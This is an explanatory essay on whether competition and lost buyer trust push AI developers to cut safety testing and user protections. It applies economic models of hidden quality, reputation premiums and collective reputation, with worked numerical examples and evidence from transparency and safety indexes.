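# Race-to-the-bottom dynamics in AI safety and user protections when buyers lose trust

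## The claim and what would count as evidence for it

In a race to the bottom, each competitor lowers a standard because its rivals have done so or may do so, and all of them end up with lower standards than they would have chosen together. The phrase is familiar from American environmental politics, where states may relax pollution rules to draw business from one another. Critics now apply it to the companies that build the most capable AI models, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. They fear that, to avoid falling behind, these companies will test their models less, release them sooner and go back on promises to users.

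*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019), written while all three worked at OpenAI, sets out the basic argument. If one company moves money from safety to speed, its chance of finishing first rises and its competitors' chances fall, which gives them a reason to do the same. Once they all have, the companies are in much the same order as before, but their products are riskier. A price war has the same structure, but customers mostly benefit from it. This kind of competition does damage when, as with pollution, some of the harm falls on people who had no say in the deal.

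### From lost trust to lower standards

A longer version of the argument adds buyers' trust, and starts with what they can check. A bank choosing a model can compare prices and test the model's abilities, but it cannot check how hard the developer looked for dangerous behaviour. Cambridge-led researchers examined 30 AI agents, programs that carry out tasks for a user, and found formal safety and evaluation documents for only four, according to the University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds*. The developers had published plenty about what the agents could do.

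Then a scandal breaks, or a company drops a promise. Buyers conclude that assurances mean little, which lowers market trust, the share of sellers whom buyers believe to be careful. If buyers don't believe a careful developer, it can charge no more than a careless one, so it can't earn back what it spent on care. Its rivals meanwhile keep releasing models, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) points out that a developer that holds a model back for more tests risks losing market share to less cautious competitors. The careful developer cuts back its tests and the others do the same. Standards fall, and the missing tests may allow another scandal.

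Any of these steps could fail, including the loss of trust. *Why a swift AI pause is unlikely* (Olson, 2026) described deep distrust of the leading AI companies, and of the outside evaluators close to them, after four of the companies endorsed a possible pause in September 2026. But the doubters in that account were officials, investors and business rivals, some of whom suspected the leading companies of wanting to preserve their lead. Their distrust doesn't show whether customers feel the same way or buy differently because of it.

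Others reject the conclusion. Rinehart (2026), in *AI Has Been A Race to the Bottom, Towards Alignment*, argues that competition to release new models has also created powerful incentives to build better tools for alignment, that is, for making a model behave as people intend. In *'AI 안전' 놓고 갈린 빅테크⋯경쟁사끼리도 손잡았다*, written for a Korean news site, 정 (2026) reports that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, thinks competition and legal liability already give companies enough reason to make AI safe. If Rinehart and Zuckerberg are right, rivals should copy or exceed one another's protections in a race to the top. This is possible in a market, since a bank that fears an expensive failure may well pay extra for a carefully built product, provided it can tell which products are carefully built.

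### Hidden quality, lost reputation and the race to be first

The chain contains three separate causes, and it is easy to take evidence for one as evidence for the others.

When buyers cannot see quality, protections can weaken even without a scandal or time pressure. Economists use the term "hidden action" for a seller's choice that the buyer cannot observe, such as skipping a test. The problem is worst with a credence good, whose quality the buyer cannot judge even after using it. *From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty* (2025) examines AI in markets for credence goods, where an expert can supply a cheap treatment and charge for a better one. Users soon notice some flaws in an AI model, such as clumsy prose. But a model's readiness to help a stranger plan an attack is much closer to a credence good, since an ordinary customer could use the model for years without finding out. In the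 extreme case, careful sellers leave the market altogether, as in George Akerlof's "market for lemons", which *When Life Gives You AI, Will You Turn It Into A Market* (2026) applies to AI.

Reputation can still keep a seller careful. If customers who catch a seller cheating leave for good, the seller has a quality premium to protect, which is the margin above cost that makes staying careful worth more than cheating once and losing its customers. Askell and colleagues therefore expect companies that look far ahead, and deal repeatedly with the same customers and regulators, to take safety into account. A loss of trust removes this incentive, because a seller whom buyers already believe to be cheating loses little by cheating. If loss of trust is the cause, standards should hold until the scandal and slip after it, even though buyers could see no more of the seller's conduct before the scandal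 than after it.

Firms can race to be first even when buyers are fully informed. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, modelled two firms that either release a product immediately or spend a period testing it. In one version, testing reveals every unsafe product before it does harm, and immediate release loses money on average. The two firms would do best collectively if both waited, but each may release without testing because a firm that first has the market to itself keeps more than half of it later. The model can also produce the opposite result. When the firms' risks are alike and testing is poor, each may delay its release and let the other discover the dangers.

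Firms can also race to the bottom when they understand the risks. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that observe each other perfectly and know exactly how the risk of a disaster grows with the technology. The competing firms still develop the technology at least as far as a monopolist would, and can go further. The paper uses "trust" to mean one firm's belief that its rival is rational enough to stop, not customers' trust in firms. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) found that in markets with many firms, a firm may keep racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) even if it expects the prize to be worth less than nothing. AGI here means a system that matches or exceeds people across a wide range of mental work. Dziuda explains in the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over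 safety* that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it had taken part, so it may as well try to win.

Developers also hurry for reasons other than racing, though. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) splits the incentive to hurry into the contest with rivals, the part of the danger that a developer imposes on others, and discounting, a preference for profits now over profits later that even a developer with no rivals would have.

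The causes need different remedies. A trustworthy inspection would let a careful firm prove its care to buyers who can't judge quality themselves, and it may restore a lost reputation, but firms would still be rewarded for being early.

### Safety standards and user protections

A safety standard is something a developer does to prevent harm from its models, such as testing, before release, whether a model would help someone make a biological weapon. A user protection is something the developer grants its users, such as a setting that keeps their conversations out of the training data for later models.

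AI safety and user protections may respond to competition quite differently, because their failures harm different people. Economists call a harm or benefit an externality when it falls on people outside the transaction and so is not reflected in the price. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives the example of an AI system that produces sexual images of people without their consent, harming victims who may never have bought anything from the developer. Many failures harm both customers and outsiders. Askell and colleagues cite Volkswagen's 2018 recall of more than 8,000 cars over a brake part whose failure would have endangered both occupants and pedestrians.

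If every customer knew exactly what every developer did, a company that trained on private conversations against its users' wishes would lose the customers who minded. But a company that skipped testing whether its models could help someone build weapons might lose very few, since hardly any customer expects to be the victim. Standards for that kind of safety testing could therefore be too low even in a market with perfect trust, and restoring trust would not raise them much.

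User protections are less secure in practice than this suggests. What a company does with stored conversations is itself a hidden action, because users can't observe it. Users may also put up with a new policy they dislike because, as Choi and colleagues note, a personal AI agent that has learned their habits is hard to replace.

### Signs of a race

Standards can fall without any race. Four signs would make a race the more likely explanation, though none of them is proof.

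Firms cut protections after their rivals do, and give that as the reason. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), in which seven reviewers grade nine companies, recorded that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally as their models approached danger thresholds. Some made the pledge depend on what competitors do. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) observed that the institute campaigns for strong action on AI risk and that several of its reviewers share its worries. This is a reason to discount the grades more than the changes, which anyone can read in the companies' own policies. Max Tegmark, who chairs the institute, thought that all the laboratories had given in to their incentives and that Anthropic, which revised its policy in 2026, was the most striking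 case, according to Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* (2026). A stated reason is weak evidence by itself, because blaming rivals is convenient for a company that wanted the cut anyway.

A better way to check whether firms cut protections because their rivals did is to see whether they copy their rivals' improvements just as readily. In a race to the bottom, competitors have much less reason to match improvements than cuts. David Konisky tested for this asymmetry in American states' enforcement of air, water and hazardous waste rules from 1985 to 2000. According to the abstract that Good Authority reproduced, the states responded to their economic competitors but did not show the asymmetry. Later, in *The Environmental Race to the Bottom, Revisited*, Konisky and Woods studied 35 years of enforcement of surface mining and air pollution rules and did find it. Even with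 decades of records from dozens of states, the answer depended on the period and the rules examined. AI offers much less data for such a test, with only a handful of leading companies and a few years of published policies.

In a race to the bottom, firms that are behind should cut protections more than firms that are ahead, since a comfortable lead leaves time for caution. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) describes an equilibrium in which the follower develops at full speed while the leader goes a certain distance beyond what safety research can handle and then pauses. But when the risk of disaster is low, both firms in the model develop at full speed, so equal haste would not refute a race. The record in the Future of Life Institute's index is mixed. Of two firms chasing the leading developers, xAI fell from fourth place to seventh between the last two editions,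 while Meta rose from sixth to fourth. The test also needs evidence of changes over time, because a firm that is behind may have had low standards all along.

If the claim is right, hidden protections should erode before visible ones. A company that publicly withdraws a privacy setting will get complaints from customers, but outsiders may not notice if it shortens a test from ten days to two. This pattern would point to hidden quality as the cause, because a firm that cared only about speed would cut whatever caused delay, visible or not. It is also the hardest sign to observe, since outsiders cannot see the cuts that matter until a leak, a lawsuit or an audit exposes them. The small number of safety documents for AI agents shows how much is out of sight, but it doesn't show that anything has been cut.

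Finally, the cuts should be largest where being first brings the greatest advantage. In the model of Choi and colleagues, a race to the bottom becomes more likely as the first-mover advantage grows. They trace that advantage to data from early users, the use of a good model in building the next one, and switching costs. One would then expect a developer to shorten the tests that delay its main model, and to keep work that costs as much money but causes no delay. The prediction fails if being first brings little advantage, which Askell and colleagues concede may be the case because latecomers can copy the leader's research and learn from its mistakes.

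### Other explanations for the same decline

A common shock, such as pressure from investors, can lower standards at many firms at once without any firm reacting to another. Mills (2026) reported in *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox* that OpenAI and Anthropic were both preparing to sell shares to the public in September 2026, and that both faced pressure to justify enormous valuations with better and better models. Cuts to safety made for that reason would come at about the same time, with no regular order of leader and follower. Improvements could also have a common cause. Rival laboratories have adopted similar safety frameworks, which are published policies that state which dangerous abilities a developer tests for and what safeguards follow. *Two Anthropics* (2026) remarks that shared regulatory pressure could explain the similarity just as well as Anthropic's example could.

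Firms may also learn that a rule was useless. If a test has never found anything that a cheaper one missed, dropping it lowers no real standard, and a developer with no rivals would drop it too. Learning can be hard to tell from a race because both can produce the same sequence of events, in which one company abandons a rule, nothing bad happens, and the rest follow. But a firm that has learned something should be able to show what it learned, and its reasons should apply as much to a company that is far ahead as to one that is behind. Shipan and Volden (2008), in *The Mechanisms of Policy Diffusion*, separated such motives in the spread of smoking restrictions among the 675 largest American cities between 1975 and 2000. In the same data, they found cities learning from earlier adopters, competing with their neighbours, imitating larger cities and yielding to state governments.

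The remaining possible explanation is political pressure. A government can ask for fewer restrictions as a customer, or make clear that it wants speed. In a September 2026 post quoted by Mills, President Trump wrote, "Whoever wins AI, WINS!" According to the Future of Life Institute, several companies that had banned military uses of their models reversed course from 2024 to 2026. Competition for defence contracts or pressure from the state could explain this, and the two can work together. Konisky and Woods found that the states' race to the bottom in surface mining grew stronger during Republican presidencies.

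## Why careful sellers lose when buyers cannot see safety

The standard account of how hidden quality can weaken protections comes from George Akerlof's *The Market for "Lemons"* (1970). It showed that when buyers cannot tell good used cars from bad ones, the bad ones can drive the good ones off the market. When Akerlof shared the Nobel prize in economics, the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2001) called the article probably the most important single contribution to the economics of information.

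### Used cars

Someone who has driven a car for a year has a good idea whether it is a lemon (American slang for a bad car), but a stranger who might buy it does not. The stranger will therefore pay the same for a good used car as for a lemon. That price has to be lower than the price of a new car, because otherwise anyone with a lemon could swap it for a new car and probably get a better one. Owners of good cars can't get what their cars are worth, so many keep them, and most of the cars for sale are lemons. Akerlof compared this with Gresham's law, which holds that bad money drives out good, but with coins both the spender and the recipient can usually tell which are bad.

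With many grades of car instead of two, the market can disappear altogether. In Akerlof's example, the quality of cars ranges evenly from 0 to 2. A car is worth its quality to its owner and one and a half times its quality to a buyer, so both sides could gain from the sale of any car. At a price of 1, only people whose cars have a quality of 1 or less will sell, so the average car on offer has a quality of 0.5 and is worth 0.75 to a buyer, less than the price. If the price drops to 0.75, the owners of the best remaining cars withdraw them, and the average car is then worth only about 0.56 to a buyer. In general, at a price of p the average quality is p/2, which a buyer values at 3p/4, so no car sells at any price. If everyone had known the quality of every car, and buyers had enough money, trade would have created an average gain of half a unit per car.

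Akerlof thought something similar happened in health insurance, where the buyers know more than the sellers. As the premium rises, healthy people drop out, the average customer is sicker, and the premium no longer covers the claims. In a 1956 survey of American families, 63% of people aged 45 to 54 had hospital insurance, but only 31% of those over 65 did. The figures fit the theory but don't prove it, because group policies, the most common kind, generally went to people with jobs.

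In all these markets, buyers judge each product by the average. Akerlof pointed out that a seller who improves its own product therefore raises the price that every seller gets, and keeps only a small part of the gain. Dishonest sellers also do more damage than the losses of the customers they cheat, because they prevent honest trade that would otherwise take place.

### A market for AI assistants

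The same reasoning applies to AI, illustrated here with invented numbers. A careful AI assistant, whose developer has tested it thoroughly, costs 12 to supply and is worth 15 to a buyer. A careless one costs 4 and is worth 5. Buyers cannot tell them apart, so they pay what they think an average assistant is worth. If b is market trust, the share of sellers that buyers believe are careful, the price is 15b + 5(1 − b) = 5 + 10b. A careful seller covers its costs only if b is at least 0.7.

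| Market trust (b) | Price | Careful seller's profit per sale | Careless seller's profit per sale |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 13 | 1 | 9 |
| 0.7 | 12 | 0 | 8 |
| 0.6 | 11 | −1 | 7 |
| 0 | 5 | −7 | 1 |

Suppose that 80% of sellers are careful and buyers know it. Then a scandal at one company makes buyers think that only 60% are. No developer has changed its conduct, so the average assistant is still worth 13, but the price falls to 11. Careful sellers now lose 1 on every sale, so they leave. Because buyers overestimated the share of careless sellers, only careless sellers remain, and buyers pay 5 for their assistants.

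A sale creates value equal to what the product is worth to the buyer minus what it costs to supply. A careful seller's sale created 3, and the average across the original market was 2.6. A sale in the remaining market creates only 1. Careless sellers' profit also drops, from 9 to 1 per sale, because most of it came from buyers who thought they were probably getting a careful product. Careless companies would therefore like the careful ones to stay in business, but none of them gains by becoming careful itself.

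Trust is harder to rebuild than to lose. A careful seller that returned to the market alone would get 5 for a product that costs it 12. Careful sellers could cover their costs only if buyers believed that at least seven in ten sellers were careful, and buyers would have no evidence of this.

The example can't show how close any real market is to its threshold. A developer tests a model once and then sells it to many customers, so the cost of care per customer falls as the company grows. If a careful assistant cost 8 instead of 12, careful sellers could survive until trust fell below 0.3. The example also leaves out harm to people who are not customers. If each careless sale did more than 1 unit of such harm, the remaining market would do more harm than good.

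### Developers choose how careful to be

The owner of a good used car can keep it or sell it, but gains nothing by turning it into a lemon. An AI developer, however, may gain a lot by making its product less safe. Suppose there are five developers of equal size, four of them careful, and buyers know how many are careful but not which ones. The price is 13, and each careful developer earns 1 per sale. If one of the four quietly stops testing, its costs drop from 12 to 4 per sale. Even if buyers learn that only three careful developers remain, the price falls only to 11, so the one that stopped testing earns 7 per sale while the other three lose 1. If buyers don't find out, the price stays at 13 and it earns 9.

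Good cars leave the used-car market because buyers' low opinion of used cars has pushed the price down. But a developer that can hide how careful it is saves 8 per sale by being careless, however much buyers trust the industry. Even perfect trust therefore can't keep developers careful in a one-off sale. They need another reason, such as the hope of selling to the same customers again, the fear of lawsuits or the convictions of the people in charge. The decline may also be hard to see, because a developer that has cut its tests keeps selling under the same name and the number of companies and products doesn't change.

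Akerlof also assumed that sellers know what they are selling. A developer may have to run expensive tests to find out what its model does in rare or dangerous situations, and if it skips them, neither the developer nor the buyer knows.

AI products also differ from the example in that they combine qualities buyers can see with qualities they can't. Prices reflect the visible ones. In Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), the best model that anyone can download trailed the leading closed model by three points in capability, at 60% of the price. The single price in the example therefore means that, among products that look equally good, care that buyers can't see earns no premium.

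This gives developers a reason to move money from hidden qualities to visible ones. Their reporting fits that pattern. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual survey of the field, found that almost all the leading developers publish their models' scores on tests of ability, but few publish scores on tests of safety, fairness and the like. The report also cites research in which making a model safer made it less accurate. Where that happens, a careful assistant will look worse to a customer who compares it with a careless one on everyday work.

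Some aspects of safety are easier to see, at least for outsiders with the time to measure them. On one accuracy test in the same survey, 26 leading models made things up at rates ranging from 22% to 94%. But ordinary use can also make models look safer than they are. On a safety test called AILuminate, several leading models were rated "Good" or "Very Good" under normal conditions, and all the models did worse when testers tried to get around their safeguards.

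### Why careful developers don't simply prove it

A careful seller can respond by showing buyers the evidence. In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published an argument that this can solve the problem without a regulator. Suppose every developer has a safety score between 0 and 100, the scores are evenly spread, and anyone can check a score once its owner publishes it. If nobody publishes, buyers assume that each developer scores 50, so developers above 50 do better by publishing. The remaining developers then average 25, so those above 25 publish too. The average of the rest drops to 12.5, and the process continues until only the worst developers have no reason to publish. Economists call this process unraveling, and it ends with buyers taking silence as a sign of the lowest quality.

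If this worked for the AI assistants above, careful developers would publish their test results, charge 15 and earn 3 per sale. Careless developers would get 5. A scandal at one company would not hurt the others, since nobody would have to rely on a general opinion of the industry.

*When Life Gives You AI* (Erlei, Cau and colleagues, 2026) explains that unraveling happens only if buyers can verify quality and disclosure costs nothing. Without verification, a careless developer can claim to have tested its model extensively as easily as a careful one can. Every developer makes the claim, buyers learn nothing from it, and developers all receive the same price again.

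Published test scores are better evidence than announcements, but outsiders can rarely check them. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) graded 13 developers on whether they disclosed each of 100 pieces of information. Twelve of the 13 published tests of their main model's abilities, but only AI21 Labs and IBM released the code and prompts outsiders would need to repeat them. None disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the test questions, and a model trained on those questions may score well without being very capable. Only AI21 Labs, Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI published tests of their model's risks when they released it, and outsiders could repeat only IBM's. Eight companies listed the safeguards built into their models, but only three published evidence of how well the safeguards worked.

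Disclosure also has drawbacks. Wan and colleagues point out that good capability scores help sell a product, whereas a published list of risks may help an injured customer sue. This legal risk could be greatest for careful developers, since a company that looks harder for dangers will probably find more of them.

Silence is also hard to interpret. A developer that publishes no risk tests may have had bad results, may never have run the tests, or may be guarding its methods from competitors. For example, companies have not published the training compute (the amount of computation used to build a model) for the leading models, although they know the figure and could publish it at once, as Ritchie (2026) observed in *AI leaders say they want to be transparent*. The heads of OpenAI and Anthropic had both called for openness in September 2026. This omission gives buyers little reason to conclude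 that all the leading models are unsafe, because computing is expensive and companies have commercial reasons for hiding how much they use.

Buyers may not assume the worst about a seller who discloses nothing, even when they should. Erlei and colleagues review studies showing that makers of healthier foods volunteer nutrition information, while makers of less healthy foods often don't. When governments made nutrition labels compulsory, shoppers changed what they bought. If shoppers had already assumed the worst about every unlabelled product, they would have learned little from the new labels. In other markets, sellers have delayed bad news, buried it or made their products harder to compare.

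### Developers' transparency in 2025 and 2026

If unraveling were happening among AI developers, disclosure should spread as buyers grew suspicious of those that stayed silent. The average score in the transparency index rose from 37 out of 100 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, but fell to 41 in 2025.

The drop is a poor measure of how much the companies changed. Wan and colleagues kept only 9 of the 100 questions unchanged, added 55 new ones and made several others stricter. They also graded four companies for the first time, and all four scored below the average. The nine companies that appear in both the 2024 and 2025 editions averaged about 49 in 2025. The earlier rise is also an imperfect measure, because in 2024 companies could earn points by submitting a report with information they had never published.

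The drop in companies' willingness to disclose information is better evidence of a retreat. The share of contacted companies that agreed to submit a report fell from 74% in 2024 to 30% in 2025, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the project's own summary. One company that declined said its team was too busy. AI21 Labs, one of the most open developers in both years, stopped publishing how much computing and energy it had used to train its model. The larger changes in score included losses of 37 points for Mistral, 29 for Meta and 14 for OpenAI, and considerable gains for IBM and Writer.

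These figures only weakly support the idea of a race to the bottom. IBM scored 95, the highest mark in the index's history, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14 in the same market. Wan and colleagues conclude from the spread that openness depends mostly on how much each company cares about it, and that outside pressure does little to raise or lower it. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all scored in the middle, between 31 and 46. The researchers suspect that large companies want to avoid an embarrassing rank but see no benefit in an excellent one. Sellers would behave this way if their buyers didn't pay for disclosure, which is the part of the lemons problem that matters most here.

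The type of customer may matter. The three highest scorers sell mainly to businesses, which have more money at stake than individual users and more staff to read technical documents. But businesses don't always insist on transparency. One company refused to take part because it thought this kind of disclosure was unsuitable for a firm with business customers.

Direct requests for information can also work. By the end of 2024, 11 of the 16 companies that had promised the Biden administration to protect their models from theft had published nothing about how they did so. In the 2025 index, 8 of 13 companies described their protections, some for the first time and because the researchers had asked. The two groups of companies differ, so the figures don't measure the improvement exactly.

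Evidence from 2026 shows little recovery. Mozilla examined sixteen notable models that anyone can download and found that none came with the description of training data that the accepted definition of open-source AI requires. On a separate openness index reported by Stanford HAI, only two models earned any points for disclosing the data used in their main stage of training.

Openness and safety are different, since a developer can describe weak tests in full detail. Anthropic scored only 46 for transparency in 2025, yet it led five of the six areas in the Future of Life Institute's safety index of July 2026, as Krishan (2026) reported in *The "Safest" AI Company Is Reportedly Linked to a Strike*. Low transparency makes it harder for buyers to tell careful developers from careless ones, but it doesn't show which kind a developer is.

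### What buyers do when most systems are bad

A lemons spiral can start only if buyers suspect that quality has fallen and then pay less or stop buying. Erlei and colleagues tested how people behave in that position. They recruited 330 people online and gave each 30 decisions, ten each on whether a picture of skin showed signs of cancer, whether to approve a loan and whether a hotel review was genuine. For every decision, people could answer themselves or delegate to one of ten simulated AI systems. A right answer earned 30 coins, worth about ten pence, and people learned immediately whether they had been right.

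Good systems gave the right answer 90% of the time and bad ones 15%. From earlier studies, the researchers expected people to be right about 55% of the time on their own. Depending on the group, 3, 6 or 9 of the ten systems were bad. Some groups saw only the systems' names, while others also saw an accuracy score for each system. A low score always meant a bad system, but a third of the bad systems had high scores. Another group of 30 people, who faced nine bad systems, saw a rating of each system's data as well and could identify the good system with certainty.

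The table compares what people could expect from delegating, calculated from these settings, with what they did. The share of decisions delegated covers both the groups that saw only names and the groups that saw accuracy scores.

| Bad systems in ten | Right answers from a random system | Right answers from a system with a high score | Decisions delegated | Extra coins per task when scores were shown |
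|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 68% | 81% | 60% | 36.4 |
| 6 | 45% | 65% | 48% | 23.8 |
| 9 | 23% | 34% | 33% | 8.0 (not significant) |

Partial information helped as long as bad systems were not too common. With three or six bad systems, accuracy scores raised earnings by 36.4 and 23.8 coins respectively per task of ten decisions, or roughly one more right answer in ten. People who saw the scores didn't delegate more often, but they chose better systems when they delegated. With nine bad systems, three of the four systems with high scores were bad, so even someone who used the scores perfectly would have done better without AI.

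Full information raised earnings by 91.4 coins per task compared with names alone. People in that group could see which system would be right nine times in ten, but they delegated only 57.7% of their decisions and lost about a fifth of what they could have earned. Erlei and colleagues suggest that people may have been overconfident, wanted to stay in control or still distrusted AI. A careful developer that proved its quality might therefore win fewer customers than the unraveling argument implies.

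When nine in ten systems were bad and people had no sure way to find the good one, they still delegated about a third of their decisions. The lemons theory predicts that they would have stopped almost entirely. Demand fell as bad systems became more common, but by much less than predicted, because people misjudged how many systems were bad. They guessed too high when three in ten were bad and too low when six or nine were, and their guesses hardly improved over 30 rounds of immediate feedback.

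The experiment covers only the buyers' half of the spiral. It had fixed prices and no real sellers who could leave the market or cut their costs. The researchers replaced the pool of systems after every decision, so participants couldn't go back to one that had served them well. They also used accuracy in place of safety. Buyers who can't see safety even after using a product would presumably learn more slowly than the participants did, so demand would fall even less. Larger stakes might make it fall more, since a bank choosing an assistant for thousands of employees has more reason to investigate than a volunteer who stands to lose ten pence.

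If real buyers are as slow to react, the price of AI assistants may never collapse as it does in the example, but developers would still have a reason to stop being careful. Suppose buyers still believe 80% of developers are careful after the true share has dropped to 10%. They keep paying 13 for assistants that are worth 6 on average. The few careful developers still earn 1 per sale, so they can stay in business, but they could earn 9 if they stopped testing. Standards could then fall a long way while trust stayed high, and customers would bear the loss.

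## What a loss of trust does to the reward for being careful

Buyers who can't see how careful a developer is may still find out later, through a leak, a lawsuit or an accident. If they would then leave, a developer that skips its tests risks losing future sales. Reputation can therefore keep hidden quality high without courts or inspectors, but only if those future sales are valuable enough to protect.

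### The quality premium

*The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance* (Klein and Leffler, 1981) works out how much profit a firm must expect on future sales to keep its promises. It assumes that no court enforces promises, that sellers care only about money, and that buyers tell each other about every bad purchase, so a firm that cheats one customer loses them all. Even then, every firm cheats if competition has pushed the price down to the cost of good work, because losing future sales doesn't hurt a firm that makes no profit on them. Buyers foresee this and pay only for the lowest quality.

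Firms stay honest only if the quality premium is large enough that cheating would lose them more in future profits than it saved. Klein and Leffler traced the idea to Adam Smith, who observed in 1776 that goldsmiths earned more than other workers of equal skill because customers trusted them with precious metals.

The size of the premium follows from a short calculation. Suppose careful supply costs c_s per sale, careless supply costs c_c, and the price is p. A careful developer then earns p − c_s in each period, which could be a year. It values a unit of profit in the next period at δ, a number between 0 and 1, a unit in the period after that at δ², and so on. From the next period onwards, its profits are worth δ(p − c_s)/(1 − δ) today. If it is careless for one period it saves c_s − c_c, but with probability q its customers find out and never come back. Care pays if the expected loss is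 at least as large as the saving:

qδ(p − c_s)/(1 − δ) ≥ c_s − c_c

Solving for p gives the lowest price at which the developer stays careful:

p ≥ c_s + (c_s − c_c)(1 − δ)/(δq)

The condition is the same for a developer that plans to cheat until somebody notices.

In the example of the AI assistants, a careful one costs 12 and is worth 15 to a buyer, while a careless one costs 4 and is worth 5. Let δ be 0.9 and q be 0.5. Buyers who trust every developer pay 15, so a careful developer earns 3 per sale and its future profits are worth 27. Cheating saves 8 but carries an even chance of losing the 27, an expected loss of 13.5, so the developer stays careful. If market trust falls to 0.8, buyers pay only 13, so the developer earns 1 per sale and its future profits are worth 9. The expected loss from cheating is now 4.5, which is less than the 8 saved, so the developer cheats.

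| Weight on the next period (δ) | Chance that buyers catch a cheat (q) | Price needed for care | Market trust needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1 | 12.89 | 0.79 |
| 0.9 | 0.5 | 13.78 | 0.88 |
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 16.44 | no level is enough |
| 0.8 | 0.5 | 16.00 | no level is enough |

No buyer pays more than 15 for an assistant worth 15. If cheating is hard to catch, or if developers care less about the future, that price can be too low to make being careful worthwhile, and reputation then fails even without a scandal.

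A scandal can do damage at a higher level of trust than the lemons problem alone would suggest. Careful sellers can cover their costs until market trust falls below 0.7, but with δ at 0.9 and q at 0.5, they have a reason to stay careful only while it is at least 0.88. Between those two levels, they make a profit but would make more by cheating. Suspicion is also self-fulfilling, since buyers who think a fifth of developers cheat will pay a price at which every developer wants to cheat.

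Shapiro (1980), in *Premiums for High Quality Products as Rents to Reputation*, derived the same premium for a market that new firms can enter freely. A newcomer has to sell at the price of the lowest-quality product until buyers have seen what it makes. The premium it earns afterwards only repays that early loss, so a firm that charges well above its costs is not necessarily exploiting anyone. Shapiro found that the premium has to be larger when customers buy rarely, when flaws take a long time to appear, when buyers are slow to change their minds, and when quality is hard to detect even after purchase (Shapiro's example was safety features).

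Reputation can protect the qualities of an AI assistant that customers eventually notice, because many customers subscribe by the month and can leave quickly. It offers almost no protection for the rest, such as testing for dangerous abilities, because customers would rarely find out about a skipped test. With a 2% chance per period of catching such a cheat, the price needed in the example would be about 56, for a product worth 15.

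Klein and Leffler added that the premium has to rise if customers forget, talk little to one another, or keep arriving without knowing a firm's history. Many AI customers arrive without that knowledge. The number of Americans who use AI weekly grew by 36 million in three months of 2026, according to the marketing news site PPC Land.

Competition on price can remove the premium, just as distrust can. If a price war pushes the price in the example from 15 to 13, developers have the same reason to cheat as if trust had fallen to 0.8. A developer that sells below cost to win customers has no present premium to lose, so only the profits it hopes for later can deter it from cheating. Klein and Leffler saw one partial substitute in spending that a firm can't recover if it fails, such as years of advertising for its name. Buyers can see that spending and infer that the firm expects to stay in business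 long enough to earn it back.

A legal minimum also helps, even for firms that exceed it. Shapiro showed that the higher the minimum, the less a firm can gain by cutting its quality to that level. Suppose a law required enough testing to raise the cost of careless supply from 4 to 8. Cheating would then save only 4, and the price needed to keep firms careful would fall from 13.78 to 12.89, which even the doubtful buyers with market trust of 0.8 would pay. The drawback, in Shapiro's analysis, is that people who would have been happy with a cheaper, worse product can no longer buy one.

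### When buyers blame the whole industry

The discussion so far has assumed that each firm has its own reputation. Klein and Leffler noted that if customers can't tell which firm sold them a bad product, the firm that cheated shares the resulting losses with the whole industry. Most real markets are between these two cases. Buyers know a little about each seller and otherwise rely on what they think of sellers in general.

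*A Theory of Collective Reputations* (Tirole, 1993) models this case with workers and employers. Some workers are always honest, some always cheat, and the rest do whatever pays. The chance that an employer discovers a worker's past cheating depends on the number of past offences. Employers offer the more valuable job only to workers they trust enough. In a mostly honest group, a worker with no known offences gets that job, so a clean record is worth keeping. But when a group has a bad reputation, employers suspect even workers with no known offences, and honesty earns very little. Two groups with identical members can end up in these opposite conditions because their histories differ.

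Tirole then supposed that cheating became more profitable for a single period. Workers who cheated during that period have tainted records and little reason to reform. New workers arrive with clean records, but employers can't distinguish them from the old ones, so the newcomers meet the same suspicion and start cheating too. The group stays corrupt long after everyone who cheated in that first period has left, and a crackdown that lasts one period doesn't undo the damage. Tirole presented this as an example, not a general law, and the result depends on old members leaving slowly enough.

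If this held for AI, one bad year could spoil the market for careful companies founded later. But a group's reputation matters only to the extent that buyers can't see each company's record, and the leading AI companies are few and well known, so buyers can probably judge them individually.

In 2008, melamine, an industrial chemical that makes watered-down milk pass protein tests, was found in Chinese milk and infant formula. In *Collective Reputation in Trade*, Bai, Gazze and Wang (2019) combined export records with government inspection reports to distinguish dairy firms with contaminated products from those without. Compared with the trend for Chinese industry, the contaminated firms' export revenue fell by 84%. The effect on uncontaminated firms was 64% as large, which implies that they lost roughly half their export revenue.

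The difference between those losses, about 30 percentage points, was an exporter's reward for having a clean product during the scandal. That is much smaller than a firm might have expected for having done nothing wrong. Innocent firms also could not easily prove their innocence. Firms that government inspectors had cleared did no better than firms that nobody had inspected, perhaps because foreign buyers trusted the inspectors no more than they trusted the dairies.

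Innocent firms suffered less in countries where people knew more about which firms were involved, and established exporters suffered less than new ones. This suggests that AI companies would be less exposed to each other's scandals than the dairies were, since they sell under their own names to customers who often read about them. A new AI developer without a record would be more exposed, as the new exporters were.

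### When distrust makes sellers more careful

Distrust lowers the price buyers will pay, but it may also make them harder to fool. A suspicious bank can hire its own testers, demand documents or insist on the right to audit, all of which raise q in the formula. If buyers still paid only 13, they would have to catch nearly nine cheats in ten to keep developers careful. If the checks convinced them to pay 15 again, they would need to catch only three in ten. So demands for proof work mainly by restoring the price for developers who can meet them.

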